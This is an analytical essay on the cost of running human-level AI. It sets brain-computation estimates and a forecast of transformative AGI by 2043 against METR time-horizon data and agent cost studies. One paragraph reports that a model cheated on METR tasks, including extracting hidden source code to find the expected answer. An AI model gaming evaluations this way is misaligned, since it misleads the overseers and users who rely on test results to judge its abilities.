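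The last method estimates the brain's computation from its internal communication. AI Impacts estimated how many signals cross the brain's connections each second and compared this with a benchmark of how fast supercomputers move through a network of links. Supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could cross per second, and at that ratio the brain would have between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a single V100, a 2017 chip, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

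Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is below 10%. These are personal judgements, and Carlsmith's training is in philosophy. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low numbers.

Neuroscientists also lack a good way to find out which details matter. They have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had used it to simulate a worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is therefore best read as an estimate that assumes fairly simple models of neurons are good enough.

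### Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹

Dettmers (2015) got a figure a million times higher than Carlsmith's central one. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued that simple models leave out most of what a neuron does. Neurons receive signals on branching fibres called dendrites, and experiments had shown that dendrites can produce spikes of their own, which amplify signals in neighbouring branches. Dettmers concluded that one neuron resembles an entire convolutional network, the type of program then used to recognise images. The estimate multiplies these numbers:

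One estimate of the brain's computation is 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 200 steps per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time-steps) × (5 branches × 50 dendrites × 5 time-steps) ≈ 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, objected to three features of the product. First, it multiplies the number of synapses by the number of branches, which counts a separate calculation for every pairing, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A program could process each synapse, total the results for each branch, and then combine the branches, so the two numbers should be added, which removes a factor of about 250. Second, the formula pairs each of five recent moments at the synapse with each of five at the branch, a factor of 25, where a program could store the neuron's current state and update it. Third, most synapses have received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds,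 so a program could skip them and reduce the computation by another factor of about ten.

Together these changes make the estimate about 50,000 times smaller. Byrnes asked readers not to treat the result as a new estimate of the brain's computation, because the criticism shows only that the old one lacks support. In December 2025 Byrnes added a note withdrawing some of the post's other details but expressing more confidence than ever in this part.

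Dettmers called 10²¹ a lower bound because it leaves out the proteins and genes that also alter how neurons behave. Under Carlsmith's approach, a model can summarise these processes if it gets the cell's outgoing signals right, because a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing those signals. Changes in gene activity also happen over minutes or hours, so simulating them takes few operations per second. Whether a short summary would reproduce the signals accurately is an empirical question, and Dettmers may still be right that these processes add to the total.

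### From the cost of simulation to the cost of intelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, started from the power used by the Blue Brain Project's supercomputer, which drew about 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons of cortex. Scaled by neuron count, a whole mouse brain would take 2.7 megawatts and a human brain 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of brain activity, about 30,000 times slower than real time, so Stiefel and Coggan multiplied their power estimate by a further 30,000.

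They put the result into what they call the Erasi equation:

*E*(ASI) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

The paper estimates the power that an artificial superintelligence would need as *E*(ASI) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*. *E*(brain) is the power of one brain, which the paper takes to be 12 watts, and *f* is how many times less efficient computers are than brains, which it sets at 2.7 × 10¹³. *G* is the number of people the machine has to outdo, and *s* is the margin by which it has to outdo them. The paper sets *s* at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Outdoing one person would then take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Outdoing all eight billion people together would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts.

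Stiefel and Coggan's value of *f* is wrong. They give 9 × 10⁸, but dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.2 × 10⁸. Correcting this, and setting *s* to 1 for a machine that only equals one person, lowers the requirement to 81 terawatts. That is still nearly 70 times American capacity, so their conclusion still holds. Their figures imply about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s for a human brain in real time, more than 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate.

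The weak step in the argument is from simulating a brain to equalling it. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, and that leaving out precise biological detail might save a factor of a thousand. But they insist that the machine must still do the same amount of computation, much as pulling a cart a given distance takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it.

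The comparison fails because physicists can measure the work of moving a cart without reference to the ox, but nobody has a measure of the computation in an intellectual task that is independent of the method used. In the multiplication example, the method changed the amount of computation by a factor of 30 million. The reasoning behind the comparison also implies that simulating someone multiplying two numbers in real time would take terawatts, yet a pocket calculator can find the product using the power from a small solar cell.

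Stiefel and Coggan's argument is stronger for abilities that nobody has reproduced by other means. Their example is building a footpath, which takes spatial planning, several tools and a variety of materials. If only a close copy of a brain could do such work, automating it would cost as much as the copy. The argument therefore needs evidence that no shortcut exists, but they mostly assume this.

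### Are brains close to the physical limits?

Dettmers argued that because brains use a lot of energy, evolution should have made them do as much as possible with the calories available. He therefore thought it naive to expect engineers to do better with far less computation. Jacob Cannell, who wrote the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency*, also believes that evolution has brought the brain close to the limits of physics, but he is much more optimistic about machines.

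Cannell's case depends on using a realistic energy limit. Landauer's limit of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit assumes ideal conditions. A fast switch that almost never fails needs more, and Cannell puts the practical minimum at around 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Moving signals along wires takes additional energy, and is the main use of energy in both brains and chips. On this view, chip-makers are now reaching the same limits that brains reached long ago through evolution. Chips therefore cannot become vastly more efficient than brains, but their slowing progress is also a sign that they are approaching what a brain can do.

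These limits are evidence against Dettmers's estimate. At 10²¹ operations a second, a 20-watt brain would have 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each operation, a fiftieth of Cannell's minimum for a single reliable switch. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would have 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, enough for 20,000 switches, which is a reasonable number for one arithmetic operation. Someone who thinks the brain is efficient and bound by these limits therefore has reason to prefer a figure much nearer Carlsmith's.

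Critics can dispute how close the brain is to the physical limits on energy efficiency. Carlsmith cites an estimate that neurons use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Cannell would answer that this minimum leaves out the energy needed to compute reliably and to send signals over a distance. But the energy needed to send a signal depends on the medium as well as on physics. Light can travel kilometres through optical fibre with modest losses, and glass fibre was never available to evolution.

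A second reply is that efficient hardware can still be badly suited to a job. Carlsmith points out that a person multiplying two 32-bit numbers mentally uses a great many spikes to do the work of one FLOP. The brain also had to stay small, grow from a limited genome and evolve from earlier designs. Natural selection favoured efficiency at recognising predators and food, but not at tasks such as auditing accounts.

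Cannell's claim also concerns only energy, which is a small part of what a machine costs to employ.

### Converting the estimates into dollars

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws up to 700 watts. The newer B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws about 1,000 watts. Rental prices vary by supplier and contract, so the table assumes a round $3 an hour for an H100 and $5 for a B200. It also assumes that electricity costs $0.10 per kWh and that the rental price includes it.

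| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | H100 chips | Power | Electricity per hour | H100 rent per hour | B200 chips | Power | B200 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 7 watts | $0.0007 | $0.03 | 0.004 | 4.4 watts | $0.02 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 watts | $0.07 | $3 | 0.44 | 440 watts | $2.20 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kilowatts | $7 | $300 | 44 | 44 kilowatts | $220 |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 700 megawatts | $70,000 | $3 million | 440,000 | 440 megawatts | $2.2 million |

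Whether human-level AI would be economical depends on which row's estimate is correct. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the machine would cost less than even Hosu's $2-an-hour worker. At 10¹⁵, it would cost slightly more than that worker but about a tenth as much as someone earning $25 an hour. At 10¹⁷, it could compete only with very highly paid specialists. At 10²¹, there would be no market, because all the electricity that data centres used in 2025 could have powered only enough H100s to run about 80 brains.

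The dividing line falls inside Carlsmith's range. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, $25 an hour rents about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and $2 an hour rents about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Doubling or halving the assumed rental price moves the line by a factor of two, which is small compared with the factor of 10,000 that Carlsmith's range spans.

Grace made the same calculation in April 2015, when an hour of one FLOP/s cost about $10⁻¹³. Matching Moravec's estimate of the brain then cost $3 an hour, and running the most detailed of the simulations she considered would have cost $1 trillion an hour. The computation in the 10¹⁵ row would have cost $100 an hour, over 30 times the rent assumed here. Grace expected prices to fall tenfold every four years, and at that rate they would have fallen several hundredfold by now. The comparison suggests that prices have fallen more slowly than she expected, but it is loose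 because rents include a supplier's profit and the two figures may count operations of different precision.

Rated speeds also overstate how much computation a machine performs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Carlsmith assumed enough memory and fast enough connections to keep the arithmetic units busy, but the problem of supplying data has since become central to the sceptical case. Dettmers returned to it in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), and argued in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) that moving data to and from memory now constrains progress. His opponent on the podcast was Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that works on making AI software run faster. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) sets out Fu's position that developers vastly underuse the chips they have, and that designing software and hardware together could bring another tenfold gain.

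Both could be right about today's chips. If software gets only 30% of an H100's rated speed, the machine in the 10¹⁵ row costs $10 an hour instead of $3, which is still less than the $25 worker. For estimates a few times higher, such poor use of chips would make the machine more expensive than the worker. It would not change the result for the 10¹³ row, where the machine is cheaper either way, or for the 10²¹ row, where it is too expensive even at full speed.

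### What present models imply

Language models offer a check that does not depend on neuroscience. A model performs roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A model with a trillion parameters that used all of them would need about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, and about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second, which is more than ten times as fast as people talk. The figure is lower for the many large models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and higher when a model works through long documents.

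A tenth of an H100 could do that much arithmetic, but a trillion parameters would not fit in one H100's memory, so the developer has to spread the model over many chips and recover the cost by serving many users at once. The row for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore understates the cost of running one large model for one person, and is more accurate for a busy service.

In 2020 Carlsmith gave three examples of tasks that a brain-equivalent computer should be able to do: write code to solve a complex software problem within an hour, review a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and earn a perfect score in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within six hours. AI systems can now write such code and solve Putnam problems. Reviews are harder to judge because human reviewers often disagree.

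These results are difficult to reconcile with the idea that intellectual work requires 10²¹ FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain would perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold for a very large training run, in less than three hours. Developers have produced models that program well with training runs of about that size. The gap remains even if a hard problem takes many attempts. Running a thousand copies of the trillion-parameter model on one person's job would be expensive, but it would use 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, still 10,000 times less than Dettmers's figure.

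Stiefel and Coggan would not accept this evidence, because they don't count success in limited domains, including written text, as proof of human-like intelligence. They hold that a machine has to replicate the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. That standard is reasonable for a theory of intelligence, but employers pay for finished work and can buy it one domain at a time.

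The models' performance is weak evidence of how much computation a brain performs. Dettmers could be right that neurons perform 10²¹ operations a second and still be wrong about how much computation a machine needs to write software, because the brain also controls a body, interprets what it sees and keeps learning. A system that did nearly all intellectual work might need more computation than present models use, and brain estimates are one of the few guides to how much more. For work that models already do, the price developers charge per token is better evidence of the computation required than any count of synapses.

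## The argument that running human-level AI will stay too expensive

If matching a brain takes about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a machine worker is far too expensive to sell. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, combines an estimate nearly that high with nine other obstacles and puts the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind Carlsmith's report. It is the most detailed numerical version of the premise that machines will cost more than people.

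The contest defined its target as AI that developers can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the price at $25 an hour for the machine equivalent of one person. Their target requires AI to meet that price across nearly all work, including manual jobs, so a cheap machine that could do only half of all jobs would not qualify.

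That is a much higher bar than human-level AI, and the authors said so. They expected stunning progress within 20 years, and Sanders said in the online discussion of the paper that they would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition. They put the chance of meeting their definition by 2100 at 41%. Their argument is about how long machines will remain too expensive, so it gives little support to Hosu's stronger claim that human-level AI is not worth pursuing.

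### The ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten steps that must all succeed by 2043. Each probability is conditional on the steps above it succeeding, and the last column gives the running product.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Inference costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
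| Companies invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not cause a fatal delay | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause one | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not cause one | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not cause one | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not cause one | 95% | 0.40% |

The last five rows allow for disasters that happen but don't push the date past 2043. For example, the paper puts the risk of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over 20 years. The 95% in that row implies that about half of such depressions would push the date past 2043. The row for delay caused by AI covers the possibility that an expensive superhuman system warns people to slow down.

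### How the inference estimate works

The 16% for inference is the lowest number in the table. The calculation behind it starts from the brain:

1. A computer needs about a million FLOP/s to do the work of one synapse. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, a brain comes to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP/s.
2. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so it would take between 100,000 and a million of them to match one brain.
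3. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the machine costs between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.
4. The target is $25 an hour, so the cost has to fall by a factor of between 10,000 and 100,000. The authors' "five orders of magnitude", or five factors of ten, is the upper end of that range.

The gap can close if chips become cheaper or if software needs less computation than estimated for the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave probabilities to a range of values for each and combined them in a grid. They counted only the combinations below $25, leaving out those at about $25. The table below is a simpler illustration that starts from their lower figure of $250,000 an hour.

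| Computation needed, compared with 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2023 chip prices | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 |
| A hundredth | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 |
| A thousandth | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 |
| A hundred-thousandth | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.03 | less than a cent |

The last row uses Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that figure, the hardware was already cheap enough in 2023 and only the software was missing. The dispute over the 16% is therefore mostly about step 1. A commenter who tried different inputs in the paper's online calculator also found that the result depended surprisingly heavily on the chance that a machine needs less than a thousandth of the assumed computation.

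Sanders accepted that the brain figure could be somewhat too high. It relies on the size of an artificial neural network that imitates a single neuron, and a smaller network might do the same job. It also assumes that a neuron firing up to 100 times a second carries that much information, which could make the figure too high by another factor of ten. Sanders thought lowering the figure by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the inference step, raising the final probability to between 0.65% and 0.9%. But Carlsmith's central figure is lower than the original brain figure by a factor of 100,000 to a million.

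### Is a million operations per synapse plausible?

Paul Christiano, whose comparison of brains with a 2017 chip Carlsmith had cited, was the main critic in the discussion. One of his objections was about energy. He argued that a FLOP on 16-bit numbers erases at least 16 bits, so 10²⁰ FLOP/s erases 1.6 × 10²¹ bits a second. At Landauer's limit, that takes about 5 watts, a large share of the power the brain uses. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, it takes 48 watts, more than twice the brain's total.

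Sanders replied that a multiplication doesn't have to erase any information, since a computer that keeps one of the two inputs along with the product can recover the other. Sanders also denied believing that brains work at Landauer's limit, and thought the limit mattered less than people often think.

Other researchers have disagreed about the minimum energy of a synaptic event, but both positions are hard to reconcile with the paper's figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calculated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. If he is right, the brain's 20 watts can power only about 10¹⁶ bit erasures a second. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objects that a synapse does an analogue multiplication and addition, which needs far more energy than he allowed. In that case the brain is closer to its limits, but each event uses more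 of the 20 watts, which again leaves too little power for a million separate operations per synapse every second.

This objection does not apply if the paper's figure describes the computation a digital computer would need to imitate neurons, because a brain's energy use does not limit how much computation it takes to simulate that brain. But then, as with the simulated multiplier circuit, the figure is a poor guide to how much computation a machine needs to do the job. Sanders denied assuming that AI must simulate neurons precisely, and suggested that the first machines to meet the definition might need anything from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Even the bottom of that range is ten times Carlsmith's central estimate and about a hundred times what a trillion-parameter language model uses to write 50 tokens a second.

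Christiano thought existing machines were better evidence than biology. By the paper's figures, replicating the part of the brain that handles vision would take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet programs already matched people on many measurable tests of perception. He made a similar argument about self-driving cars. The paper implied less than a 15% chance that anyone could match a brain by 2043 with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, the equivalent for driving is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but self-driving cars were using about 10¹⁴. He concluded that anyone who believed the paper should have been astonished that such cars worked at all.

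Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change the estimate, because the cars still learned slowly and had trouble with heavy snow, crowded car parks and unusual events such as a firefighter waving them past a blaze. Handling those well might take far more computation. Sanders also said that the first systems to do a job tend to be inefficient, and conceded that the paper should have spent some pages on how quickly their computing requirements would fall. A forecast for 2043 depends on how much computation the software of that year will require, and developers would have had years to improve on the first version.

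### Learning in parallel

The 40% for learning reflects how long people take to master a job. If the right algorithms arrived in the late 2030s, developers would have only a few years to train machines for nearly every occupation. The paper raises the concern that much of this learning has to happen in sequence, because a learner often needs to see the result of one attempt before making the next.

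Christiano answered that developers can run tens of thousands of copies at once and pool what they learn. He expected 10,000 copies to cut the elapsed time at least tenfold. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, seemed to need about 10,000 rounds in sequence and to use most of its computation on attempts that run in parallel. For an hour-long task, 10,000 rounds would take a little over a year.

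Sanders agreed with nearly all of this, but thought interaction with the real world would be the bottleneck. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, could play against itself at high speed because a computer can simulate the board and score the result. But a driving system needs a fleet of cars, and often human supervisors. Sanders found it hard to imagine a machine becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children at once, though he was open to raising the 40%.

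Each position is reasonable for some kinds of work. Computers can quickly check work in software and mathematics, so parallel practice should help a great deal there. It should help less with a chief executive's work, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was right. The 40% is easier to defend as the chance of fast learning across nearly all jobs than as the chance for most intellectual work. Developers also have to train a skill only once and can then copy it, which weakens the comparison with people.

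### Does multiplying ten steps give too low an answer?

Several commenters suspected what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities. The method fails if some stages are unnecessary, if there are other routes to the outcome, or if success at one stage makes the next more likely than the forecaster allows.

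Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection. They acknowledged that any framework with ten factors almost inevitably gives a low number, but said their steps were general enough to cover different routes and their probabilities were conditional. For example, their 46% for chips and power assumed that AI was already on course, and would have been much lower otherwise. Conditional probabilities answer the charge that the steps are correlated, provided the forecaster gets them right.

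Some of the forecast's estimates look wrong. One commenter pointed out that the risk from war depends heavily on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, but that the forecast already assumes a massive expansion of chip production by that stage, which would probably make Taiwan less critical. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that the war estimate might be too pessimistic.

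The inference and chip steps raise a similar problem, because both depend on how much computation a machine worker needs. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 100 million machine workers would need 100 million H100s, drawing 70 gigawatts, somewhat more than all data centres used in 2025. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, they would need 100,000 times as many chips and 100,000 times as much power. If inference becomes cheap because software needs little computation, expanding chips and power is no longer much of an obstacle, and in most such futures 46% is too low for the chip step.

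Christiano objected to multiplying probabilities for factors that only cause delay. Suppose five independent influences are each as likely to speed progress up as to slow it down, and the outcome depends on their sum. The chance of a better-than-average total is a half, but the chance that all five are favourable is about 3%. On this view, a war makes the 2043 deadline harder to meet, and faster progress elsewhere could make up for it. Sanders replied that the paper gave the chance of a war causing a delay past 2043, not the chance of a war. That answers part of the objection, but how long a delay must be to miss the deadline still depends on how much time the other steps leave to spare.

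Another commenter added events that could speed progress up, such as an international race to build AI, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive AI system, or an economic boom that attracts huge investment. If each has a 5% chance of bringing a late project back on schedule, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. This raises the overall forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance for each event, the forecast is still about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and gave much higher numbers. The commenter conceded that it takes more to bring a project that is decades late back on schedule than to delay one that is barely on time.

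### Large effects before full parity

A forecast about nearly all tasks depends on the hardest ones. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy well before it learned as efficiently as people. He thought some of the paper's estimates made more sense as predictions that there would always be some task machines could not do. Such a gap need not limit their overall effect. People also cannot do some tasks that machines can, and nobody concludes from this that people are economically unimportant.

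He also thought that automating research and development would make the remaining steps happen sooner. An expensive or uneven system could help design cheaper chips, better robots and more efficient software. Sanders expected some acceleration, but thought it would mostly continue the existing trend. If AI did half the work at a laboratory with 400 employees, the laboratory could do the work of 800 but would still have to wait for experiments and pay for computing. Both thought the speed of AI's self-improvement was probably their biggest disagreement.

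Importantly for Hosu's argument, a product can be profitable long before it meets the paper's standard. The same machine doesn't also have to teach swimming to be profitable.

### Recomputing the forecast

The table changes the authors' probabilities one after another and leaves everything else as it was.

| Assumption | First five steps | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's figures | 1.1% | 0.40% |
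| Inference at 50% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Inference at 90% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| Inference and learning at 90% | 13% | 5.1% |
| Inference, learning and algorithms at 90% | 20% | 7.6% |
| The same, with chips and power also at 90% | 39% | 15% |
| The same, with the robot step removed | 66% | 25% |

The forecast would pass 1% if the probability of the inference step alone rose to 40%, so the "less than 1%" in the title is fragile. But the forecast would stay low even if cheap inference were certain, because the other nine steps would limit it to 2.5%. Someone who rejects the paper's estimate of the brain would also have to dispute several of its other numbers to conclude that transformative AGI by 2043 is likely.

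The last row is closer to describing the machine in Hosu's argument, since human-level AI needs to do only intellectual work. Its estimate is still pessimistic mostly because of the five derailment steps, which together have a 38% chance of success. Those steps cover risks of delay, which have little bearing on whether the machine would be too expensive to run.

### What has changed since 2023

Progress in language models is most relevant to the first three steps. The models' success at programming and mathematics suggests that the 60% estimate for the algorithms is too low, at least for intellectual work. It also shows that training can produce a wide range of skills in far less time than a person needs to grow up and go to school. But it doesn't show whether machines can learn jobs where feedback is slow or expensive.

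The part of the argument about inference costs has changed most. The paper estimated that a human-equivalent machine would cost at least $250,000 an hour to run, but developers already sell models that can program using a tiny fraction of the computation it assumed. This does not show that a machine could do a person's whole job for $25 an hour, because the rest of the job might need much more computation or more human checking.

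Spending on chips and data centres has also grown enormously, which makes the chips-and-power step more likely. However, that step would require a far larger expansion if each machine worker needed 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Most of the period covered by the derailment steps is still to come.

Success with text and code does little to change the robot step. Some commenters thought this step unnecessary, because an AI system could hire people to do physical work. Sanders replied that it would be silly to call all work automated if the chief executive were a machine but everyone else still had to go to work. Christiano argued that how good a robot needs to be depends on how capable the AI controlling it is, so a very capable AI could manage with existing robots.

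Sanders offered market evidence against that. Plenty of generally intelligent people would operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet companies rarely hire them to do it. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades and have excellent sensors, and robots were too expensive or not good enough to compete with them. If a human mind at $1 an hour could not make those robots profitable, an artificial mind of the same quality would not have done so either, even if it cost nothing to run.

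## What AI work costs today beside human work

For work that AI systems already do, anyone can measure the cost ratio (inference cost divided by human pay), because developers publish prices per token and employers know what they pay people. It is harder to determine how long the task would take a person and how often the AI gets it right.

### How long a task agents can finish

Much of the evidence on both points comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its main metric, the time horizon: the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

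1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. An average of the successful times gives the task's length.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the task's length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

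The hours measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

The table gives horizons for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these horizons from METR's data file in October 2026. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
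|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

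Only 5 of the 228 tasks behind these figures take a person 16 hours or more, so METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

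In June, METR (2026) could not get a usable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

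The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In January METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, and its current fit gives about 129 days since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times moved by less than 10%, but an error in those task times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) calculated in March that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

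The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI systems can do is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI systems have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

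The human times also weaken the cost comparison. METR's testers start each task with no knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task in one hour, which would halve the cost of the human work and double the ratio of AI cost to human cost.

### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

A horizon that doubles every few months is worth less to employers if the cost of reaching it grows even faster. The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether this was happening in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of using it on a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and costs $20 to use on such a task, its hourly cost is $10.

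Ord worked from a METR chart that plots each agent's horizon against the money spent per task. METR could not simply give him the costs, because it keeps spending until an agent's performance stops improving, and often well beyond that point. The human line is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task, and human work costs $120 an hour at best. The agents' lines rise and then flatten.

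Ord marked two points on each agent's line. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon below this point and less than doubles it above. At the "saturation point", the line has almost flattened, and spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%.

The agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3) at their sweet spots. They cost much more on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its plateau began. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as a person.

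Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that the gap between the work agents can do in principle and the work worth paying them to do will keep growing. He described the leading systems as impractical, like Formula 1 cars.

Ord had doubts about his own figures. The chart covered few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models were only METR's estimates, based on the older and expensive o1. He thought the true costs of these models, which include the two most expensive agents in his analysis, might be several times lower. He advised against relying on the finding that some models cost as much as people.

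### The case that they are not

In 2026, a critic replied to Ord on LessWrong using METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. For each model, the critic took successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon, estimated their cost from the number of tokens, and divided it by the human cost of the same tasks. For recent leading models, the ratio was roughly 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

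The critic also asked how fast the horizon would grow if employers would pay no more than a set fraction of the human cost. This "affordable" horizon is the longest task at which an agent has at least an even chance of both succeeding and staying within the cap. With a cap of one thirty-second of the human cost, or $3.75 an hour against Ord's $120, the affordable horizon still doubled about every three months. Looser caps gave almost the same growth rate. The tightest caps excluded some models altogether.

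The two results differ so much mainly because Ord divides a budget large enough for long tasks by a shorter horizon, which is like dividing the price of a four-hour job by an hour and a half. The budget in METR's chart is a limit on spending for any single task. An agent's 50% horizon depends on its results across tasks of all lengths, including ones much longer than the horizon, so the agent needs a budget large enough for those tasks to reach its full horizon. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but by Ord's method it needed a budget of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, the critic found that the method overstated the median cost of a success by a factor of 9 to 64.

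That objection seems right about the cost of a typical task. Ord's figures are better read as the cost of pushing an agent to its limit. They show how much more an employer would have to spend to widen the range of tasks the agent can do, and that this extra spending soon adds very little. They do not show what the employer pays for ordinary work within that range.

The 3% figure also has weaknesses, some of which the critic pointed out. It counts only successful runs, and agents probably succeed most often on tasks that are cheap for their length. If half the attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the figure doubles to 6%. Including failures noticeably raised the figures for o1 and o3, whose failed runs cost a lot, but made little difference for most other models. The agents also ran on different supporting software, which affects costs, and may have had practice on similar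 benchmark tasks.

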